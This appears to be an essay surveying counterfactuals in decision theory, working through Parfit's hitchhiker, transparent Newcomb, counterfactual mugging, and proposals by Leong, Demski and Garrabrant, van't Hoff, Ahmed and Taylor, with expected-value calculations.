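A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if he expects her to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he is very good at telling when people are lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver's motives are understandable, unlike those of the beings who set up most such puzzles.

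Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the driver is right 99% of the time. A traveller who follows causal or evidential decision theory won't pay in town, because she is already safe and paying would only cost her $1,000. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay. If the driver's mistakes are equally common either way, the average losses are

Would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

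Would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

### Asking a non-payer what she does in town

If the driver is never wrong, a hitchhiker who never pays can't be in town, because the driver would have left her in the desert. *Perfect Predictor* calls situations like being in town "conditionally consistent", since they are possible only for agents who make certain choices.

This also makes it unclear what the driver is predicting. He wants to know whether she would pay if he took her to town. But given the rest of the story, she can't get there, so both "if she were in town, she would pay" and "if she were in town, she would not pay" are vacuously true. If he relied on the first conditional, he would rescue her, she would refuse to pay, and his prediction would be wrong.

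Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, has the same difficulty. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. If the predictor is perfect and the agent sees the million, the agent will leave the $1,000. Taking both boxes would contradict the setup, so the agent seems to have nothing to decide.

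Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's, because in each the agent gains $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that she will then give up $1,000. Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, perhaps because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved their life.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking two full boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the agent would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, functional decision theory (FDT) gives these values for her response to a full one:

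Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She can see the million as she does this calculation, but when she supposes that she takes both boxes, she imagines a world where the second box is probably empty. Schwarz calls FDT's advice here "insane".

### Raw and decision counterfactuals

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual world. A decision counterfactual changes the action and leaves the past alone, as an intervention does. A raw counterfactual is a consistent world in which the past and the agent's character also differ as much as the new action requires.

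Suppose a traveller has paid a driver who predicts perfectly, and we ask what would have happened if she had kept the money. In the decision counterfactual, she is in town with an extra $1,000, so the driver's prediction was wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the driver is never wrong. In the raw counterfactual, she was never going to pay, so the driver left her to die.

FDT comes closer to a raw counterfactual, but it still supposes that a function returns an output it doesn't return. Leong would instead imagine a different function that does return that output, and substitute it wherever the agent's own function appears, including in the predictor's reasoning. He doesn't specify how similar the two functions must be.

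We can use raw counterfactuals to work out what happens to people who never pay, but not what they would do in town. The table shows four ways to interpret that question.

| Approach | What we suppose about someone who never pays | Is it consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rare errors | The driver took her to town by mistake | Yes, but the driver is no longer perfect |
| Use an input | Her decision procedure receives the observations of someone in town | Yes, although the observations are false |
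| Allow for simulation | She is the driver's simulation and sees a simulated town | Yes, if the driver predicts by simulating her |
| Erase knowledge | She doesn't know whether she reached town | Yes, but the question is now which kind of traveller does better |

### Rare errors and false inputs

Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* gives an example of the first approach. The driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, rescues anyone if he draws 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if he draws 120, we can imagine that he drew 1 and ask what a non-payer would then do in town.

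As with trembles and random exploration, the answer may depend on the error we added. A program that pays perfect drivers and cheats all others would refuse to pay with the lottery in place, so we would wrongly conclude that a perfect driver should leave the program in the desert. Making errors rarer wouldn't help, because the program cheats any driver who could make one.

Leong prefers to ask how an agent would respond to an input. The inputs are numbers, with 1 standing for the start in the desert, 2 for arriving in town and 3 for staying in the desert. A fixed procedure converts observations into one of these numbers, and the agent's decision program converts the number into an action. Someone who pays can reach town, so we can convert what she would observe there into 2 and give that number to a non-payer's program, which returns "don't pay". The driver is a perfect predictor if he always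 correctly predicts the program's output for input 2.

This makes the driver's question precise. We can run a program on the number 2 even if the agent it controls never reaches town. It also explains how someone can commit to an action in a situation she will never be in, since she is committing to a response to certain observations.

But a program that analyzes what its input means may detect the contradiction. If it chooses by searching for proofs, it could then prove anything about either action, and spurious proofs would again be possible. Leong acknowledges that an earlier writer had found this problem. His numbered inputs avoid it by assuming that the program has a response to each number, but he doesn't explain how it should choose one. He also considers the question "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" We can consistently give a program a false report about the digit, but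 the report doesn't specify what else the program should change.

### Simulations and erased knowledge

A predictor might find out what someone would do by simulating her. An agent who sees a full box, or finds herself in town, could then be the simulation. If she is, she can refuse to pay in town without contradiction, because the predictor then leaves the real traveller in the desert.

This possibility even gives her a causal reason to pay. Let s be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about the real traveller as she cares about herself. Paying costs $1,000 if she is real, but saves the real traveller a loss of $1,000,000 if she is simulated. She should pay if

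s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which holds if s is more than about one in a thousand. But as Leong points out, a predictor may be able to work out her choice by general reasoning, without a complete simulation. An agent who knew this would be sure that she was real, and the argument would give her no reason to pay.

Leong proposes erasing the information that leaves only one possible choice. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, we forget what the agent will do, and also that the box is full, because a full box reveals what she will do. Two consistent worlds remain. In one she sees the million, leaves the $1,000 and gets $1,000,000, and in the other she sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 is therefore better.

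An agent who sees the million could object that this answers a different question. Leong accepts that we now care about the agent at the end of the problem, whatever she saw. He also notes that erasure relies on his account of inputs. The predictor leaves the second box empty for a two-boxer because it foresees how she would respond to a full one, even though she never sees one.

Deciding how much to erase can be hard. Suppose that anyone who leaves the $1,000 can then choose between another $1,000 and $2,000, while anyone who takes both boxes can then choose between nothing and $10 million. If we forget everything about how the agent decides, leaving the $1,000 could bring $1,001,000 or $1,002,000, and taking both boxes could bring $1,000 or $10,001,000, so neither choice has a definite value. Leong recommends comparing policies that cover all the choices, and the best policy is to take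 both boxes and then the $10 million.

He suggests that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there is no decision to make. But he gives no general rule for what to erase, so two people could erase different facts and disagree about whether an agent faces a decision.

### Choosing which predictions can come true

Demski and Garrabrant consider a predictor that tells an agent what she will do. If she always does the opposite, an accurate predictor can't tell her its prediction. If she always does as predicted, the predictor can control her by choosing which prediction to announce.

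She can do better by choosing her responses in advance. Suppose she wants to go left and decides to go left whether the predictor says "left" or "right". "Right" would then be false, so an accurate predictor can only announce "left". Her response to "right" therefore helps determine the prediction, even though she never hears "right".

### The card Alice did not draw

What an agent would do in other situations can matter even if nobody announces a prediction and every situation is possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

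Bob's losses give him a reason to be honest. If his actual confidence that the card is High is b, his expected loss is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²,

which is smallest when p = b. He is good at working out how Alice thinks, but he is in another room and can't see her face. They play only once.

| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a Low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
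| Show only a High card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Before she draws, Alice should prefer never to show her card. If she then draws Low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents. Her reason to hide it is that if she were someone who shows a Low card and had drawn High instead, Bob would have taken her hidden card to be High, and she would have lost a dollar.

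Demski and Garrabrant call this an observation counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened if the agent had observed something else. Alice could easily have drawn a High card, so the antecedent of this counterfactual is possible. The question is whether she should care about it once she knows her card is Low.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* raises the same question with higher stakes. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You hear about the deal only after the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

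Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged from after the toss, paying simply costs $100. Demski and Garrabrant treat the card game as equivalent. Hiding a Low card costs Alice 25 cents, like paying on tails, and being someone who would hide it saves her 75 cents if the card is High. The card game is less contrived, since Alice needn't trust a stranger's account of a coin toss.

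Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends hiding the card and paying Omega, which is what the agent's earlier self would have committed her to do. UDT chooses a policy that assigns an action to every observation. Leong notes that such a policy includes responses to observations the agent could never make, so UDT already uses something like his account of inputs.

### Whether the other outcome should matter

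The natural objection is that Alice knows her card is Low, so no Alice with a High card exists to benefit from her silence, and she gives up 25 cents for nothing. A commenter on Nesov's essay similarly objects that the coin has already landed, the game won't be repeated, and paying can't improve the chance of getting $10,000.

Someone who accepts this objection could still pay Parfit's driver. A traveller who pays a driver who predicts perfectly is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, whereas someone who pays Omega on tails never receives anything. Refusing Omega is also consistent with everything the person facing Omega has seen, so removing contradictions from the problem doesn't give that person a reason to pay.

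The reply is based on prior commitment. Before drawing, Alice would gladly commit to never showing her card, provided Bob could see her make the commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an action, it is also rational to act as if you had, without the trouble and expense of a binding agreement. They add that a rational agent should never expect new information to leave her worse off. If Alice would show a Low card, she does better not to look at her card, provided Bob knows that she hasn't looked. Her average loss is then 25 cents instead of 50.

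According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that what is rational can change over time. On this view, Alice should commit beforehand to hiding her card if she can, and show a Low card if she hasn't committed. The argument from commitment shows that she does better if she is someone who hides the card, but these theorists deny that this makes hiding it rational once she has seen it.

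A symmetrical version of the mugging challenges them more strongly. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. Someone who would pay either way always gains $9,900, while someone who would always refuse gets nothing. This is a good reason to choose responses to both results together, but a weaker reason to pay in Nesov's original case, where the person who pays on tails gets nothing back.

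Another commenter on Nesov's essay imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise meet Omega. A policy of paying Omega is better only if

(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000,

so p must be less than about 0.33. By the time Omega asks for money, you know which of them you have met, but UDT still judges the policy by the earlier probabilities. Defenders can reply that Omega's appearance makes situations involving Omega the important ones, but that reply uses the observation that UDT was supposed to set aside.

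It is also unclear how far back the earlier self should be. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if that self could foresee every possible situation, whereas a real agent inside its environment has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. Before the coin toss, someone who had never imagined a being like Omega would have had no opinion about whether to pay it.

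## Whether counterfactual worlds are facts, models or conventions

Two people can agree about everything that happened in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about what an agent who took both boxes would have got by taking one. They can't settle this by looking at the boxes again, so it is unclear what evidence could settle it.

### Objective facts

Realists hold that objective facts settle what would have happened. For Lewis, these are facts about which worlds are most similar to ours, and for Gallow, they are facts about what causally influences what. Realism explains how people can be wrong about counterfactuals. Someone who thinks a glass would float if she let go of it is mistaken, however many people agree with her.

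The sciences also give realists some support. Fernandes points out in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that physicists don't mention counterfactuals when they formulate their fundamental theories, but scientists in other fields use them in explanations. If fundamental physics can explain why those other sciences succeed, it must be possible to specify what is physically true of our world when a given counterfactual is true.

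The main difficulty is saying which facts matter. Worlds resemble ours in many respects, and Lewis chose a ranking of those respects to fit counterfactuals we already accept. That doesn't explain why an agent making a decision should care about the ranking. Causal influence is more obviously relevant, since an agent wants to know what she can affect, but some philosophers doubt that there are any causal facts.

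### Counterfactuals without causes

Causal eliminativists, following Bertrand Russell, hold that nothing in the world corresponds to our talk of causes. Nancy Cartwright raised the usual objection, that we need causal laws to distinguish strategies that work from ones that are merely correlated with success.

Suppose that people with life insurance are more likely to live to 85 than people without it, whether or not they have asthma. Among people with asthma, 50% of those with insurance live to 85, compared with 40% of those without. Among everyone else, the figures are 90% and 85%. Overall, though, only 58% of policyholders live to 85, compared with 76% of people without insurance, which makes insurance look harmful. Policyholders do worse overall only because four in five of them have asthma, compared with one in five of the people without a policy.

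Getting this right doesn't require causes, according to van’t Hoff (2022), in *In defense of causal eliminativism*. It requires counterfactuals that hold the asthma fixed, and she takes these from physics. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer base them on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy, or roughly the disorder, of an isolated system never decreases. The best current explanation of the law assumes that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Together with the dynamical laws, this assumption gives probabilities for the world's macrostates (its coarse, large-scale conditions). Let A be a decision and M the macrostate when the agent makes it. On Loewer's account, "if A, the chance of B would be x" is true exactly when

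P(B | A and M) = x.

A box full of banknotes differs macroscopically from an empty one, so M includes the contents of the opaque box. The formula therefore holds those contents fixed without any reference to causes.

The decision rule also needs probabilities for counterfactuals that don't mention chances. Van't Hoff can't use P(B | A and M) for these, because Lewis proved that no conditional has a probability that always equals the corresponding conditional probability. She applies imaging to the physical probabilities instead. The contents of the opaque box stay fixed, so her agent takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

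One could object that these counterfactuals are causes under another name. Van't Hoff replies that causes have to be selective. If Sara aims a hose at a fire, Sam prays, and the fire goes out, Sara's action was a cause and Sam's was not. Counterfactual dependence is not selective, because something could have happened in any region of the relevant past to keep the fire burning. But it comes in degrees, which is enough for comparing strategies. Gallow could answer that causal decision theory (CDT) never needed more than this kind of influence, so van't Hoff has only dropped the word "cause", though their disagreement makes no difference to someone choosing between boxes.

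A case from the philosopher Andy Egan poses more of a problem for her view. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live without them and doubts that he is one, but he believes that only a psychopath would press the button.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −50 | 10 |
| Don't press | −24 | −44 |

If Paul is 10% confident that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 4 and not pressing is worth −42. Yet if he presses, he will probably die. Dorothy Edgington concludes that an agent should ask what her act will cause, given that she does it. An eliminativist can't ask this, because she gives every causal claim a probability of zero. Van't Hoff instead borrows Joyce's answer to Death in Damascus, on which Paul should become more confident that he is a psychopath as he leans towards pressing. His confidence settles at 67.5%,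 where both options are worth −30.5 and either is permissible. This won't satisfy anyone who already found Joyce's answer to Death in Damascus unsatisfying.

She also rejects the philosopher Huw Price's attempt to rescue causes. On his view, c causes e if c makes e more probable from the standpoint of an agent who treats her own actions as uncaused. Van't Hoff objects that this standpoint is a fiction, since our actions belong to the same physical order as everything else.

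### Models with the agent left open

On one view, a counterfactual is what a model returns for an input that nobody has observed. Someone who holds this view can accept the fiction that the agent's choice is open, although a full description of the agent might settle it. The model can be useful even if the counterfactual world doesn't exist. For example, an engineer can use the same model to predict how a bridge will behave under tomorrow's traffic and to work out how it would have behaved under a heavier load yesterday.

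It doesn't follow that any model will do. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* compares two circuits, each with a 1,000-ohm resistor carrying one milliampere at one volt. One has a supply that keeps the voltage constant, and the other has a supply that keeps the current constant. Every measurement is the same. But suppose we replace the resistor with a 2,000-ohm one:

| | Voltage | Current |
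|---|---|---|
| Constant-voltage supply | 1 volt | 0.5 milliamperes |
| Constant-current supply | 2 volts | 1 milliampere |

An engineer cannot tell which row is right from the resistor alone. She has to include the supply, and she can test her answer by swapping the resistor. Her interests determine which questions the model should answer, but some questions naturally go together. She can answer many questions about voltage and current from a few electrical properties, but she cannot work out the circuit's weight from them.

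A reader of the essay objected that "she can test it" is itself a counterfactual unless she actually swaps the resistor. The reply accepts this and concedes that counterfactuals belong to our map of the world, not to the world itself. But a map is useful only if it matches the world, and this limits which counterfactuals we can sensibly adopt.

The model view has a problem when a model omits something that matters. A thermostat makes a house behave as if turning the dial simply caused the temperature to change. Someone who relies on that simple model may expect an extra heater to warm the room, but the thermostat turns the boiler down to compensate. In Newcomb's problem, a model that leaves the choice open omits whatever produces the choice, which is what the predictor studied. We could add the predictor's method to the model, but then we would have to decide whether the prediction changes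 with the choice. We can't decide this by picking the more useful model, because the two sides disagree about which one that is.

### Conventions and the role of a conditional

A conventionalist thinks that shared usage alone fixes what a counterfactual means. Someone who says "If it hadn't started to rain, I would have been on time" is telling the listener that they didn't simply forget the appointment. Neither person needs a precise account of the world without rain, as long as both imagine it similarly, much as people can ask for a chair without agreeing on whether a beanbag counts as one.

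Treating counterfactual worlds as conventions fits the looseness of ordinary counterfactuals, such as the ones about Caesar in Korea, but a convention for talking gives nobody a reason to act. An evidential decision theorist can accept the usual way of speaking about Oswald and Kennedy and still choose by conditional probabilities. If English speakers all began to use backtracking counterfactuals, a causal decision theorist would still have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem.

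The philosopher Andrew Bacon starts from deliberation instead of conversation. He identifies the right conditional by its role in deciding what to do, through its connection with value. We can reconstruct the argument using the walker and her umbrella:

1. Leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 4, but the walker doesn't expect to get 4. She is averaging the values that leaving it might actually have, which are 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't.
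2. Each option therefore has an actual value, even if she doesn't take it and never learns what the value was.
3. An option's actual value is how good things would be if she took it.
4. So the right conditional is the one that makes this true: leaving the umbrella has an actual value of v exactly when, if she left it, the outcome would be worth v.

This rules out the material conditional, which would give leaving the umbrella several actual values at once if she takes it.

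The argument assumes that every option has a single actual value. Someone who doubts that an untossed coin would have landed one particular way will deny this. The argument is also less decisive in Newcomb's problem. After the agent has taken both boxes and found $1,000, a causal decision theorist says that taking one box had an actual value of $0, and someone who accepts the backtracking reading says $1,000,000. Both give the option exactly one value, so to choose between them we need to know what an agent should count as the result of her choice, which was the original dispute. Fernandes proposes a different role for counterfactuals, guiding how we gather evidence and reason from it, so a defender of Bacon's approach must also explain why the role of counterfactuals in deliberation should take priority.

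Another possible test is whether a bookmaker could exploit the agent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* claims that this can happen to anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones, and concludes that evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the correct counterfactuals. Such an argument might use the agent who thinks she is 80% likely to take both boxes. When she supposes that she takes one, she gives a full box a probability of 0.206 by imaging and 0.99 by conditioning. The bookmaker trades a ticket that pays $1 if the box is full, and cancels all trades unless she takes one box. Selling the ticket for 20.6 cents and buying it back for 99 cents would lose her 78.4 cents if she takes one box and nothing otherwise.

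A causal decision theorist can reply that she would price such tickets only by conditioning, and use counterfactuals only to choose actions. The essay admits the conclusion is awkward, because agents that use EDT behave foolishly in Troll Bridge.

### Leong's circle

The bookmaker argument appeals to what would happen to agents who reason in different ways. Leong, who distinguished raw from decision counterfactuals, claims that every justification of counterfactuals makes a similar appeal. He asks why he shouldn't believe that the world would explode if he published his essay. The natural answer, that agents who believed such things would do worse, already uses counterfactuals because it compares how those agents would do with how they would otherwise have done.

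Comparing decision theories by their performance assumes a set of possible worlds. An agent who starts with one set will usually find that a decision theory built on it performs well. In Newcomb's problem, someone who lets the prediction vary with the choice will conclude that one-boxers do better, while someone who holds the prediction fixed will conclude that every one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

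Leong accepts that the justification for counterfactuals is circular, because he thinks we have to begin reasoning somewhere and that imagining alternatives is a basic part of how people think. He compares this to Kant's view that the mind supplies space and time as a framework for experience, except that Leong's starting points can change in response to evidence. A critic answers that nobody would accept "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000". If circular reasoning were enough, it would justify foolish counterfactuals as well as sensible ones.

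The strongest reply to Leong is that we can test a model by its predictions. A model that predicts the result of an action gives the same result whether or not anyone takes that action, so we can compare its predictions with what happens when people do act. Someone who expects publishing an essay to destroy the world can look at what happened after people published other essays. She still has to assume that new cases will resemble old ones, but all learning from experience requires this.

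I think the reply removes the circularity for kinds of action that people often take. It doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because causal and evidential decision theorists both expect the records to show most one-boxers leaving with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. They disagree about what the two-boxers would have got if they had taken only one box, which no record can show.

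### Choosing between whole histories

An evidentialist can avoid that disagreement by not asking what would have happened. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed proposes that we see ourselves as choosing between histories that were separate all along, rather than, as we usually do, between futures that branch from a single past. These histories differ in the effects of the choice and also in its unknown causes. In most decisions, the differences in the past are microscopic and nobody cares about them. In Ahmed's bet on the past, they determine whether the agent wins, so she should choose a history in which she takes Bet 2 and the past always determined that she would.

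This resembles Dorr's account, on which the past would have been slightly different, but Ahmed needs only the probability of each history given the choice, not a counterfactual connecting the choice with the past. Every history can be consistent and obey the same laws, so he needs neither a miracle nor an impossible world.

The difficulty is that the agent is already in one of the possible histories. In the smoking lesion problem, giving up smoking is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, but she already either has it or doesn't. A causal decision theorist will say that she is finding out which history she is in, not choosing it. Ahmed's picture describes determinism well, but a critic can accept it and still deny that differences in the past give her a reason to act. And if she already knows which history she is in, she can't condition on the others.

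### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of agents that reason about themselves, considers a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X again. If it still believes that it could have taken action Y, it seems to be imagining a world in which A returns Y on those observations, which is logically impossible. Taylor proposes two ways to avoid such worlds.

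Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. A robot follows only one course of action, but while it is deciding, it doesn't know which. It can establish material conditionals, such as "if I take X, I get at least 10", and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it took X, every material conditional that starts with "if I take Y" is vacuously true, but it no longer has to decide. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* offers a related account of ordinary speech. "If I leave at four" suggests that the speaker is still deciding, while "if I left at four" suggests that she has more or less ruled it out.

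This works only while the robot is uncertain. If it becomes sure, before acting, that it will take X, it can reject Y by the same vacuous reasoning as in a spurious proof. It then takes X, as it expected, even if X is the worse action. Nonrealism also makes the choice hard for others to assess, because an observer who has already worked out what the robot will do finds every conditional about Y vacuously true, so she can't say whether Y was better.

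Material conditionals cause a further problem when the robot chooses how to respond to news it hasn't heard. Suppose bad news has a probability of 0.5, and the robot would dance on hearing it only 1% of the time. "If I hear bad news, I dance" is true whenever there is no bad news, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505. Conditioning on it lowers the probability of bad news to 0.005/0.505, or about 0.01, so planning to dance seems to prevent bad news. Taylor answers that the robot should decide whether to dance only after hearing the news. But then it can't choose its responses in advance, so it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging even if it would have liked to commit to paying.

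Taylor's other proposal, which she came to prefer, lets the source code depend on the policy, because one program can't produce two policies. If the robot's policy had been to take Y on seeing code A, its code would have been different, say B, and it would not have seen A. The impossible world came from changing the action while keeping the code. In the consistent world, something earlier led the programmers to write B. The robot's observations therefore depend on its whole policy, including actions it hasn't yet taken.

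This also blocks a common kind of spurious proof. The robot can prove that A outputs X and still consider taking Y without contradiction, because it believes its code would have been different if it took Y.

A critic worries that a world with different code may be too different from ours. Suppose the robot has gone left many times and always received 10, while going right would pay 5. To consider going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such programs exist mostly in unusual worlds. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that going right would pay 100 in a world like that, it values going right at

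0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5

and goes right, although it will get 5. Taylor replies that it is stranger still to imagine a program that maximises its reward choosing the smaller one. She expects her approach to have much in common with EDT, since both treat an action as a sign of what kind of agent took it, and she accepts that she hasn't worked out the theory. The example suggests that making a counterfactual world consistent is not enough to make it a good guide.

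### How real agents take the ten dollars

The view that counterfactuals are just something agents invent in order to choose leaves a question from Demski and Garrabrant unanswered. How do real agents work out that they should take the ten dollars if an agent that knows itself well enough can't consistently describe taking the other bill?

People reliably take the ten-dollar bill. If they invent the worlds they compare, we need to explain why they invent one in which the bill is worth ten dollars, while the proof-searching program finds a proof that taking it would yield nothing. Experience is part of the explanation, since most people have spent a ten-dollar bill. But it can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that starts with a mistaken counterfactual may never get the experience that would correct it, as happened to the agent that never tried the right-hand path.
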